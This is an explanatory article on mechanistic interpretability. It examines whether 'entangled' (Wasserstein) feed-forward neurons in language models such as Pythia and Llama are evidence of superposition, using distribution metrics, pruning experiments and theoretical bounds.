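# Entangled neurons in language models, and whether they are evidence of superposition

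## Feed-forward neurons, features and superposition

Entangled neurons are a small group of neurons in large language models whose outputs have a very irregular distribution and tend to differ widely for nearly identical inputs. Most neurons' outputs on ordinary text follow a bell curve fairly closely. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) found entangled neurons in the three models they focused on, and one of these models did much worse after these neurons lost most of their weights. They connected the finding to superposition, the idea that a neural network represents more features of its input in a layer than the layer has neurons.

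Superposition is hard to observe directly because nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model. It would be useful if a histogram of one neuron's values could provide evidence of it. Whether entangled neurons provide such evidence depends on how "neuron", "feature" and "superposition" are defined, and researchers use all three terms in more than one way.

### What a neuron computes

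A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which update these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token's vector separately. Entangled neurons are in the feed-forward step.

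In its plain form, which the Pythia family of research models uses, the feed-forward layer computes

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{up}}\,x).$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector. The matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ (the up projection) turns it into a longer vector, the activation function GELU acts on each entry separately, and $W_{\text{down}}$ (the down projection) brings the result back to the original length. The model then adds the output $y$ to the token's running vector, called the residual stream. GELU multiplies a number $z$ by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, so large positive numbers pass almost unchanged and large negative ones become almost zero. It resembles the older ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, but GELU is smooth.

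Most newer models use a gated form:

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\,\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

Two matrices now multiply the same input. The layer applies the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$, also known as Swish, to the output of the gate projection, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two resulting vectors. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, describe this design as the default feed-forward block of modern language models and attribute its advantage mainly to faster training.

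In the work on entanglement, a neuron is one row $w$ of a weight matrix, and its output is the single number $w\cdot x$, the weighted sum of the input's entries. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, takes its rows from $W_{\text{up}}$ in Pythia and from $W_{\text{gate}}$ in the gated models Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The "up" matrix in a plain (ungated) layer has the same position as the "gate" matrix in a gated one, immediately before the activation function. The recorded number is therefore the pre-activation, the value before GELU or SiLU is applied.

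Researchers outside this line of work often define a neuron differently. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe a gated neuron as having three weight vectors (a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector), with activation $\mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}})\cdot x_{\text{in}}$. If the gate vector gives $x_{\text{gate}} = 3$ and the input vector gives $x_{\text{in}} = -2$, Kong and colleagues would record 3 for the gate row, while Gerstner and Schütze would record about −5.7.

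The activation function also changes the shape of the distribution of its inputs. SiLU maps gate values of −1 and −5, which are four units apart, to about −0.27 and −0.03, which are close together and in the opposite order. So a histogram of pre-activations can have two well-separated peaks where a histogram of activations would have one.

Sawmya and colleagues use a still broader definition of a neuron. They count the rows of every linear layer in the feed-forward block, including the down projection, and take as output one entry of $WX+b$, where the columns of $X$ are the input vectors and $b$ is a constant offset. For a row of $W_{\text{down}}$, that entry goes straight into the residual stream, with no activation function after it. Some researchers would not call this a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generally reserve the word for coordinates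 that the architecture singles out, for example by applying an activation function to each of them. The architecture does not single out coordinates in the residual stream, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the model computes. A finding about rows of the up or gate projection therefore may not hold for rows of the down projection.

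### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions without firmly committing to one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the model treats that concept.

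The simplest such structure, and the usual assumption, is a direction. Each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ and, on a given input, a strength $f_i$, which is zero when the feature is absent. The vector $x$ is then roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. Some features are known to need curves or several dimensions, so this is an approximation. It does make clear what a neuron's output consists of:

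$$w\cdot x \;\approx\; \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot v_i).$$

The output is a weighted sum of features, where each feature's weight is the overlap (the dot product) between its direction and the neuron's weight vector. A neuron tracks one feature if only one overlap is large, and is polysemantic if it has large overlaps with several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Barez and colleagues again add the causal condition that changing the neuron's value must shift the model's behaviour on both unrelated concepts.

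Sawmya and colleagues call every neuron polysemantic, citing a suspicion in earlier work that all neurons are polysemantic to some degree. This convention is defensible, but it means the label cannot distinguish an entangled neuron from an ordinary one. That distinction depends entirely on their two measures of entanglement, which are how far a neuron's output distribution departs from a Gaussian and how far apart its outputs are for similar inputs.

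### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues were the first to demonstrate unambiguously that a neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They used toy networks and artificial features, and the smallest interesting case has two dimensions.

Take a layer with two neurons, so that its state is a point $(h_1,h_2)$, and three features to store. Two features could have an axis each, but the third would have nowhere to go. Place the three directions 120 degrees apart instead:

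$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. The reading for a feature is the dot product of the layer's state with that feature's direction. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The first is correct, but the other two should be zero. Their error is called interference, the effect of one feature on the reading of another, and it occurs whenever the two features' directions are not perpendicular.

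The unwanted readings are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero and leaves 1, 0, 0, which is exactly correct. Errors appear when features occur together. The table shows the arithmetic for features that are either absent or present at strength 1, with each occurring independently on 1% of inputs.

| Features present | State of the layer | Raw readings | After the ReLU | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
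| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 97.03% |
| One (here the first) | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 2.94% |
| Two (here the first and second) | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | 0.03% |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0001% |

With two features present, the layer recovers both, but at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and the state is the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading it could tell the two inputs apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red and a medium salmon share the same point, and white, which needs all three colours at once, has no representation of its own.

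The alternative to the triangle is to give two features an axis each and always read the third as absent. This is wrong on the 1% of inputs where the third feature occurs, so the average squared error is 0.01. The triangle is wrong only when features occur together, and its average squared error is about 0.00015. If each feature occurred on half of all inputs, the separate axes would have the lower error (0.5 against 0.56). The triangle is therefore better only when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

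It also needs the ReLU. Without one, the false readings of −1/2 would appear whenever a single feature occurred. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, networks with no activation function stored only as many features as they had dimensions, however sparse the features were. Networks with a ReLU did the same when features were common, but began to store extra ones in overlapping directions as the features became rarer. Five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. For three, the best arrangement is the triangle above.

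The toy example relies on features being independent, but features of real text often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference between correlated features can be constructive, because a network can arrange them so that interference from one strengthens the correct reading of another. Interference in superposition is therefore not always noise that the ReLU has to remove.

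### What counts as superposition

The short definition of superposition, unchanged since 2022, is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts a stricter definition with two conditions. Each feature in a set must have a direction that overlaps with at least one other, and a single decoder (any fixed procedure for reading features out of the layer's state) must recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. The survey counts recoverable features per dimension separately, and only a count above one means that the layer holds more features than it could if each had its own axis.

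The triangle passes the test when features are rare. When each feature occurs 1% of the time, the ReLU readout accounts for about 99.5% of each feature's variance, so two dimensions hold three readable features. The same directions and readout account for only a quarter of the variance when each feature occurs 50% of the time. Whether a layer is in superposition therefore depends on the inputs and the decoder as well as the geometry.

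Language models pose a more basic difficulty, because both conditions assume that the feature directions are known. In a trained network, they have to be estimated, by methods with well-documented failures. Whether features outnumber dimensions also depends on which part of the layer is considered. The hidden part of a feed-forward layer usually has far more dimensions than the vector $x$ that enters it, so a given number of features might exceed the dimensions of $x$ but not those of the hidden layer. An entangled neuron's pre-activation is computed from $x$, where there are fewer dimensions.

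### Why the inference runs one way

The claim that neurons are polysemantic is easily confused with the claim that superposition is the reason. Superposition does imply that some neurons are polysemantic. Every stored feature has to affect some neuron, so if each neuron in a layer responded to at most one feature, there could be no more features than neurons. Superposition means that there are more, so at least one neuron must respond to two or more features. In the triangle, both neurons do. The first takes the values 1, −1/2 and −1/2 for the three features, and the second takes 0, 0.87 and −0.87.

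Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, do not imply superposition. If two features in a two-dimensional layer each start on their own axis and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and the layer holds no more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition must be defined by feature directions, which keep their angles under a rotation, and never by the responses of neurons. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance in training, even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

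According to the same survey, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real language model comes from superposition. Barez and colleagues likewise treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They count as evidence for it both widespread polysemantic neurons and the success of methods that split activations into millions of more interpretable directions, but they note that those methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

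### Pruning, ablation and perplexity

Much of the evidence on entangled neurons comes from damaging a model and measuring how much worse it performs. Pruning sets some of the trained weights to zero, usually to reduce the compute needed to run the model. At 90% sparsity, only a tenth of the weights remain nonzero, and a neuron has to approximate its old weighted sum with those. Ablation is a broader term for removing or altering part of a network's computation to find out what depends on it. Kong and colleagues, for instance, left all the weights unchanged and replaced the negative pre-activations of selected neurons with zero.

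The usual gauge of the damage is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower is better. When Kong and colleagues applied their ablation to the 2% of neurons in each layer with the least Gaussian outputs, the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B doubled.

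A result like that is good evidence that the model relies on these neurons. It does not show what they represent, since damaging a neuron devoted to one important feature could impair the model just as much as damaging a neuron shared among many features.

A neuron counts as entangled because of a pattern in one number, $w\cdot x$, collected over many tokens, whereas superposition is a claim about how many feature directions share a space and whether the network can still read them. For entangled neurons to be evidence of superposition, their irregular outputs would have to come from several distinct features acting on the same neuron, and those features would have to overlap because there are more of them than the space has dimensions. The question is whether the experiments on entangled neurons establish either condition, or whether something simpler would produce the same neurons.

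## The view that entangled neurons carry features in superposition

Sawmya and colleagues became interested in entangled neurons through pruning. They wanted to know whether a neuron that mixes many features needs more of its weights than one that mixes few. They attribute the damage caused by pruning entangled neurons to superposition, which in their account is also why neurons become entangled. When many features crowd into too few dimensions, inputs with different features come to look alike, and some neurons must still give those inputs different outputs. They say they believe that such neurons are "a manifestation of polysemanticity in real-world language models".

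The case depends on two numbers, which anyone can compute for a neuron from its weights and a sample of text.

### The shape of a neuron's outputs

One of them is the Wasserstein distance (WD) between the neuron's output distribution and a Gaussian. Sawmya and colleagues run text from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the model and record the neuron's outputs. They standardise these by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and then compute

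$$\mathrm{WD}=\int_0^1\left|F^{-1}(z)-\Phi^{-1}(z)\right|dz.$$

Here $F^{-1}(z)$ is the value that a fraction $z$ of the standardised outputs fall below, so $F^{-1}(0.9)$ is their ninetieth percentile. The function $\Phi^{-1}(z)$ gives the corresponding value for a standard Gaussian. The integral averages the gap between these two values over all percentiles. In practice, this means sorting the outputs, pairing them in order with an equal number of sorted Gaussian values, and averaging the gaps within the pairs.

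Neurons vary a great deal in the range of their outputs. Without standardisation, WD would largely reflect that range instead of only the shape of the distribution. Sawmya and colleagues considered other measures of shape, including entropy, and judged WD the most effective, partly because it gave high scores to the neurons whose odd histograms they had noticed first.

In Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen neuron had a WD of 0.050, and an entangled one had 0.524. The entangled neuron's output is about as far from a bell curve as an output that takes only two values, each half of the time, which would have a WD of about 0.54, although quite different shapes can produce the same WD. Entangled neurons, also called Wasserstein neurons, are usually defined as the 3% of neurons in a layer with the highest WD, or the top 10% in some analyses, rather than by a fixed WD threshold.

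### How far apart similar inputs land

The other number, mapping difficulty (MD), compares inputs in pairs. For a neuron with weights $w$, inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i=w\cdot x_i$,

$$\mathrm{MD}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i<j}\left(\frac{|y_i-y_j|}{N_y}\Big/\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert}{N_x}\right),$$

where $N_x$ is the largest distance between any two inputs in the sample and $N_y$ is the median distance between two outputs. Suppose two inputs are a tenth as far apart as the most distant pair, and their outputs differ by twice the median. The ratio for that pair is 2/0.1, or 20. A pair half as far apart as the maximum, with a typical gap between its outputs, contributes only 2. A neuron has a high MD if many of its pairs resemble the first.

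Dividing by $N_x$ puts all input distances between zero and one. Dividing output distances by their median avoids problems with the maximum and the mean. The maximum depends on a handful of extreme pairs and barely reflects the rest. The mean rises in neurons with many pairs of similar inputs and distant outputs, which are the pairs of interest, so dividing by it would hide the effect. These pairs hardly change the median, but using it makes MD depend on the shape of the output distribution, since a neuron whose outputs mostly bunch together has a small median distance.

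The neuron's output is a dot product, which limits how it can separate inputs:

$$|y_i-y_j|=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\,|\cos\theta_{ij}|,$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the weight vector and the difference of the two inputs. Multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply every output gap by ten, including the median, and leave MD unchanged. What matters is direction. For two similar inputs to land far apart by the neuron's own standards, its weight vector has to point roughly along the small difference between them.

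Sawmya and colleagues plotted the distance between outputs against the distance between inputs for two neurons in the second feed-forward layer of Pythia-1.4B. For a random neuron, outputs got closer together as inputs did. For a Wasserstein neuron, fairly similar inputs could produce outputs almost as far apart as the neuron's range allowed. MD and WD were highly correlated across the neurons of that layer's up projection, so the researchers proposed WD as a measure of entanglement.

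### From crowded features to entangled neurons

The argument connecting these measurements to superposition starts from the overlapping directions in the toy models. Sawmya and colleagues reason that as features multiply, the directions of different features become more similar, and so do the inputs that contain them. Some neurons respond to several of these features and have to map them to different values despite the similarity. MD measures how much a neuron does this, and since WD rises with MD, WD also indicates entanglement.

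| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The model represents more features than the layer has neurons, so their directions overlap | Assumed, by extension from toy models |
| More features make the directions of different features more alike | Assumed |
| Some neurons must give different outputs for inputs that look alike for this reason | Assumed |
| Some neurons do send similar inputs to very different outputs (high MD) | Measured |
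| Neurons with high MD also have high WD | Measured, in one layer of Pythia-1.4B |
| High WD is a sign of features in superposition | Inferred from all of the above |

The two measured steps establish that certain neurons spread similar inputs apart and have irregular outputs, but the measurements would look the same in a model without superposition. The connection to superposition comes entirely from the assumed steps, and the second of these is the weakest.

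A space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost perpendicular. The vector that enters a feed-forward layer in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 entries. If a million features had random directions in that space, the closest pair, out of half a trillion, would still be about 81 degrees apart. Many features would overlap slightly, but no two would point in similar directions. The directions in trained models aren't random and may be spread less evenly, so real overlaps could be larger, but something other than the number of features would be the cause.

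Related meanings are one possible explanation for a high MD. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" almost never occur in the same text, so a model can save space by giving them overlapping directions. The days of the week may overlap because the model needs to represent their order and their cycle. Superposition theory describes only the first kind of overlap, but a neuron that separated Monday from Tuesday could also have a high MD. Two inputs can also be close because they share most of their features and differ in one, even when every feature has its own axis.

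### Where the neurons occur

Sawmya and colleagues studied entangled neurons most closely in Pythia-1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their most detailed breakdown is for Llama-2-7B, where every up and gate projection contained entangled neurons, but only a few down projections did.

The superposition account predicts this pattern, since features have fewer dimensions to share in the inputs to the up and gate projections. But the pattern could also have other causes. The up and gate projections come directly before the layer's nonlinear step, so they are a good place for a model to separate similar inputs that it has to process differently, whatever the reason.

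Large weights do not explain these neurons' high WD. In the second layer's up projection of Pythia-1.4B, neurons with a higher WD had slightly smaller weights on average. Only one of the layer's 8,192 neurons was in both the top 3% by WD and the top 3% by mean weight size, while about seven would be expected by chance. The high-WD neurons' weights also changed no more during training than those of other neurons, so heavy use of the training signal does not explain the high WD either, although the neurons' unusual outputs appeared early in training.

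### What happens when they lose their weights

The most striking evidence comes from pruning Llama-3-8B. Sawmya and colleagues pruned only the 3% of neurons with the highest WD in each linear layer of the feed-forward blocks. They used SparseGPT, a standard pruning algorithm that uses a sample of inputs to estimate how much error removing each weight would cause in the layer's output. It removes the weights whose removal would cause the least error and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate.

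For comparison, they also pruned equally large groups of other neurons: a random 3%, and the 3% with the highest mean output, the highest output variance or the largest average weights. Pruning the Wasserstein neurons raised perplexity more than pruning any of these groups, and far more than pruning random neurons. The gap widened as the neurons lost more of their weights.

The same held for tests of reading comprehension, factual knowledge, school mathematics and general reasoning. The model kept most of its performance when random neurons were pruned, but pruning Wasserstein neurons made it much worse at mathematics and reasoning, and made its performance collapse at 95% sparsity and above. At 95%, the pruning removes less than 3% of the weights in the feed-forward layers, so the damage is disproportionate to the number of weights removed.

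This result could mean that the neurons are unusually hard to imitate with few weights, as the argument from entanglement predicts, or that the model depends on them more. A perplexity score for the whole model cannot distinguish between these explanations. The comparison groups rule out explanations based on the size or spread of a neuron's output, but none consisted of neurons that the model is known to rely on heavily.

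In Llama-2-7B at 90% sparsity, SparseGPT reproduced the output distribution of a random neuron with a WD of 0.050 well, and that of an entangled neuron with a WD of 0.524 badly. As a neuron loses weights, its output distribution shrinks and becomes more Gaussian, so the distribution's shape changes more for an entangled neuron than for one that was nearly Gaussian to begin with. This supports the view that irregular outputs are harder to reproduce with few weights, but it isn't evidence that several features produce those outputs.

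SparseGPT also makes things worse by removing more weights from these neurons than from others when sparsity can vary between neurons. When Sawmya and colleagues pruned a layer of Pythia-1.4B to 80% sparsity overall, the top 3% of neurons by WD ended up about 6% sparser than average, partly because their weights were slightly smaller.

### Keeping them whole does not help

If removing weights from these neurons does so much damage, exempting them from pruning should help. Sawmya and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B by leaving the top 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of neurons by WD untouched and pruning the others harder to keep the overall sparsity the same. For an overall sparsity of $s$ with a fraction $x$ of the neurons left whole, the rest need a sparsity of $s/(1-x)$. The table gives the resulting perplexity on Wikitext-2, where the unpruned model scores about 5.1.

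| Wasserstein neurons left whole | 50% sparsity | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all pruned equally) | 6.22 | 7.42 | 12.73 | 33.26 | 366 |
| 3% | 6.26 | 8.02 | 14.70 | 40.40 | 396 |
| 5% | 6.35 | 8.13 | 16.03 | 46.67 | 630 |
| 10% | 6.52 | 9.23 | 19.48 | 79.53 | 8,066 |

Protecting the Wasserstein neurons made the model worse at every level of sparsity. At 80% sparsity, leaving just 3% of the neurons unpruned raised perplexity from 33.26 to 40.40. Sawmya and colleagues conclude that the harm to the other neurons, which already have few weights, outweighs the benefit to the Wasserstein neurons.

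The arithmetic makes that plausible. At 80% overall sparsity, a fifth of the weights remain, and leaving 3% of the neurons whole takes up 15% of those remaining weights. At 90% sparsity, it takes up 30%. The last entry in the table is an extreme case, because leaving 10% of the neurons whole at 90% sparsity means removing every weight from the others.

So the experiment does not contradict the finding that these neurons are fragile. It protects them by keeping all their weights, which is a lot of weights and may be far more than a Wasserstein neuron needs. A control that kept a random 3% of neurons whole would have made the experiment more informative. If that had done even more harm, the Wasserstein neurons would at least have been a better use of the weights than other neurons. The result does count against a simple picture in which a few entangled neurons do the difficult computation and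 the rest need almost no weights.

Some of the same researchers later found a remedy that doesn't require keeping any neurons whole. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) changes what the pruning algorithm preserves. SparseGPT is designed to reproduce the layer's outputs, $WX$. Their version, Whisper, is designed mainly to reproduce the differences between outputs, $W(x_i-x_j)$, for randomly paired inputs, and does this only in the up and gate projections. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters had lower perplexity when pruned with Whisper than with SparseGPT at every sparsity tested from 50% to 75%, with the largest gains at the highest sparsities.

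Most of Whisper's gain doesn't depend on similar inputs in particular. Averaging over random pairs is equivalent, up to a constant, to subtracting the mean from the inputs before pruning, and a version that does only that performs almost identically. The gain is therefore limited evidence that pruning does harm by making neurons worse at separating inputs. Wisp+, a simpler method that leaves the surviving weights unchanged, provides better evidence. For each neuron, it selects the pairs of inputs that the neuron drives furthest apart relative to their distance, and favours the weights most involved in those separations. This generally improved on random pairing and better preserved the MD of Wasserstein neurons. None of these methods assumes superposition, since they use only weights and inputs.

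### How many features a layer can compute

The triangle of three features in two dimensions only stores features. A feed-forward layer also has to compute new features from existing ones, and two theoretical papers study how many it can compute with a limited number of neurons. Sawmya and colleagues cite both papers as the inspiration for Sparse Expansion, their method of clustering a layer's inputs. Shavit co-wrote one of the two.

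Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a layer that receives $m$ features, each on (1) or off (0), with at most a fixed small number on at once. The layer's output must show, for every pair of features, whether both are on. The direct solution uses one neuron for each of the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. A pair with values $b_1$ and $b_2$ gets a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1+b_2-1)$, which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise.

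Their alternative shares neurons between pairs, so no single neuron represents a particular pair. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, so it is active whenever at least two features in its subset are on. The average of all neurons whose subsets contain both A and B shows whether both features are on. If A and B are on and everything else is off, each of these neurons has the value 1, and so does the average. If only A and a third feature C are on, the neurons whose subsets also contain C give a false signal. If each subset includes each feature with a probability of 5%, this affects about one in twenty of the averaged neurons, and the average is about 0.05 instead of 0. Larger layers allow smaller probabilities and therefore smaller errors.

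Their theorems require every reading to be within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the true value on every permitted input. If each of the $m$ input features has its own axis, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of $\log m$ (for a fixed $\varepsilon$). If the features are already in superposition, as they would be in a language model, about $\sqrt m$ neurons are enough, again up to powers of $\log m$. Small errors would build up across the layers of a deep network, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that reduce the interference. A network about $m^{2/3}$ neurons wide can then emulate a circuit with $m$ logical operations at each level, provided that few of them are on at once.

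These upper bounds show that a certain number of neurons is enough. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) used a counting argument to prove the first lower bounds, which show that at least a certain number is necessary. Suppose that a network with a fixed layout must be able, with suitable weights, to rearrange a million features into any order. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, and each needs different weights. Distinguishing them takes about 18.5 million bits, so for almost all orders the weights must contain at least that much information. With 16 bits per weight and a single square weight matrix, the layer would need at least 1,075 neurons.

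In general, for rearrangements and for lists of pairwise ANDs, computing $k$ outputs takes on the order of $k\log k$ bits of weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the matrices are square, that implies

$$n \;\geq\; c\,\sqrt{k\log k}$$

neurons for some constant $c$. Turned around, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. The bound still holds, with a different constant, if the network is wrong on a fixed share of inputs. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to it, with about $\sqrt k\,\log k$ neurons and no errors, for inputs with only a few features on at a time. When each feature matters to few outputs, the method is to give every output its own random set of neurons and route both of its inputs there.

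Storing which features are on takes far fewer neurons than computing features, since a number of neurons proportional to $\log k$ can be enough. This gap makes the theory relevant to pruning. If the number of features a network computes sets a minimum for the information in its weights, then removing weights must at some point destroy features. Sawmya and colleagues go further and suggest that a single neuron's robustness to pruning depends directly on how entangled it is.

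The two papers' results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Hänni and colleagues obtain about $m^2/2$ outputs from about $\sqrt m$ neurons, far fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's lower bound appears to allow for that many outputs. Their single layer makes every pair readable, but the readout, which is outside the layer, specifies which neurons to average for each pair. Adler and Shavit require the network itself to compute a specified list of outputs and pass them on in compressed form. Shi and colleagues likewise trace differences between published results to how the inputs are encoded, how sparse they are and whether the outputs must feed another layer, and note that the choice between exact and approximate readout does not explain these differences by itself. Results also depend on how success is defined. For one layer with random feature directions, Li, Jiang and colleagues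 (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, found that keeping the expected number of errors near zero can take more dimensions than getting every output right with high probability, because a rare input can produce many errors at once.

### What the bounds leave open about trained models

The lower bound applies to a network design that must be able to carry out every task in a family. Adler and Shavit state that it concerns what the design can express before training, not a single trained model. They sketch a possible extension to language models, which would require showing that differently shuffled training texts lead to sufficiently different models, but they do not attempt the proof. A trained network computes one function, which may have a much shorter description than most functions in the family. The theorem therefore gives no minimum number of weights for Llama-3-8B or for any of its neurons.

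Both papers assume that features are either on or off and that few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. Their results are also asymptotic, so they describe growth for very large $m$ and leave out constants. In their proof for uncompressed inputs, the number of neurons grows as the eighth power of $\log m$. Ignoring constants and the error tolerance, this is more than one neuron per pair until $m$ reaches about 10,000. Real networks might use fewer neurons than the construction in the proof.

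Researchers are still investigating, mostly in very small networks, whether training leads to such solutions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons, and Shi and colleagues cite it as an early case of neurons sharing a computation. In a later test, the outcome depended on how researchers defined the error. A network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), one group found that the usual training objective, squared error, led the network to exploit a quirk of the task instead of computing in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then changed the objective to the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more heavily. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026),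 they argue that the resulting network does compute in superposition, with a small set of neurons as the code for each feature. When they replaced the learned codes with hand-made ones, the loss was only 1.1 to 1.2 times as high.

Being able to read a feature from a layer is weak evidence that the model computes it for a purpose, because random layers can make features readable too. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a small network trained on the same task, found a similar pattern of readouts when the first layer's weights stayed frozen at random values. The theory also requires error correction, and Hänni and colleagues cite a possible sign of it in a real language model: small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small barely affect its output. They call this weak evidence,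 and it has no particular connection to entangled neurons.

The theory also gives no reason to expect a minority of unusual neurons. In the hand-built layer of Hänni and colleagues, every neuron reads a random subset of rarely active features, so its pre-activation is −1 on most inputs and its WD would be high. In their random layer, if the same number of features is active on each input, every neuron's pre-activations closely follow a bell curve, so its WD would be low. Both layers compute far more features than they have neurons. Adler and Shavit's construction reserves separate neurons for features that affect many outputs, which would make some neurons differ from others, but the proof does not link this to irregular output distributions or to fragility under pruning.

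## The view that entangled neurons are specialists in telling similar inputs apart

Sawmya and colleagues attributed entanglement to having too many features in too few dimensions. Two of them, Linghao Kong and Nir Shavit, later worked on a second study that uses the same two measures but describes the neurons differently. Kong and colleagues write that superposition makes several features share one neuron, whereas a Wasserstein neuron separates very similar inputs. They call this an "orthogonal" form of entanglement in one place and a "complementary case" in another. The word "entangled" no longer appears in the abstract they published at ICLR in 2026.

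If they are right, a neuron can have a high WD and MD because separating certain inputs is useful, however many features the layer holds. They call superposition a central driver of polysemanticity, but their experiments do not test for it.

### One pair of inputs, two kinds of entanglement

Suppose the words "the" and "for" reach a layer as nearly the same vector. The layer has three dimensions and three features, each with its own axis: one for everything the two words have in common, one for determiners (words like "the" and "this") and one for prepositions. With invented strengths, "the" is $(10, 1, 0)$ and "for" is $(10, 0, 1)$. Both vectors are about 10 units long, and they are only 1.4 units apart.

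A neuron with the weights $(0, 1, 1)$ has an output of 1 for both words. It responds to two features, and its output is the same whichever one is present. This is what entanglement usually means in work on superposition. A neuron with the weights $(-0.3, 2, -2)$ has an output of −1 for "the" and −5 for "for". It turns a small difference between the inputs into a large one, so this pair would raise its MD. The example contains no superposition, because its three features are at right angles in three dimensions.

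A neuron can show both kinds of entanglement. The separating neuron has a weight of 2 on determiners and −2 on prepositions, so it also depends on more than one feature. It is polysemantic only if determiners and prepositions count as unrelated.

### Negative values that still carry a signal

Both outputs of the separating neuron are negative. A ReLU would set both to zero, but SiLU preserves some of the difference between them (−0.27 against −0.03). Kong and colleagues argue that real models use this property. The irregular part of a Wasserstein neuron's distribution is on the positive side in OPT 1.3B, which uses ReLU, and on the negative side in Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU. This suggests that training puts the irregular part where the activation function preserves some of it.

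Research on multilingual models provides independent evidence that a neuron's negative values can help tell inputs apart. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) includes examples of neurons whose values are mostly negative for every language but have a differently shaped distribution for one of them. An earlier method, which counts how often a neuron's value is above zero, misses these neurons.

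However, the activation function removes much of the gap between two negative values. GELU maps every negative number to between −0.17 and 0, and SiLU maps it to between −0.28 and 0. Two negative pre-activations can be any distance apart, but their outputs differ by at most 0.17 or 0.28 (before any multiplication by the other branch of a gated layer). MD is computed before the activation function, so a high MD cannot show that the model uses the separation, and an intervention is needed to test this.

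Kong and colleagues zeroed only the negative pre-activations of the 1% of neurons with the highest WD in each gate projection of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base. In Llama, that is about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer.

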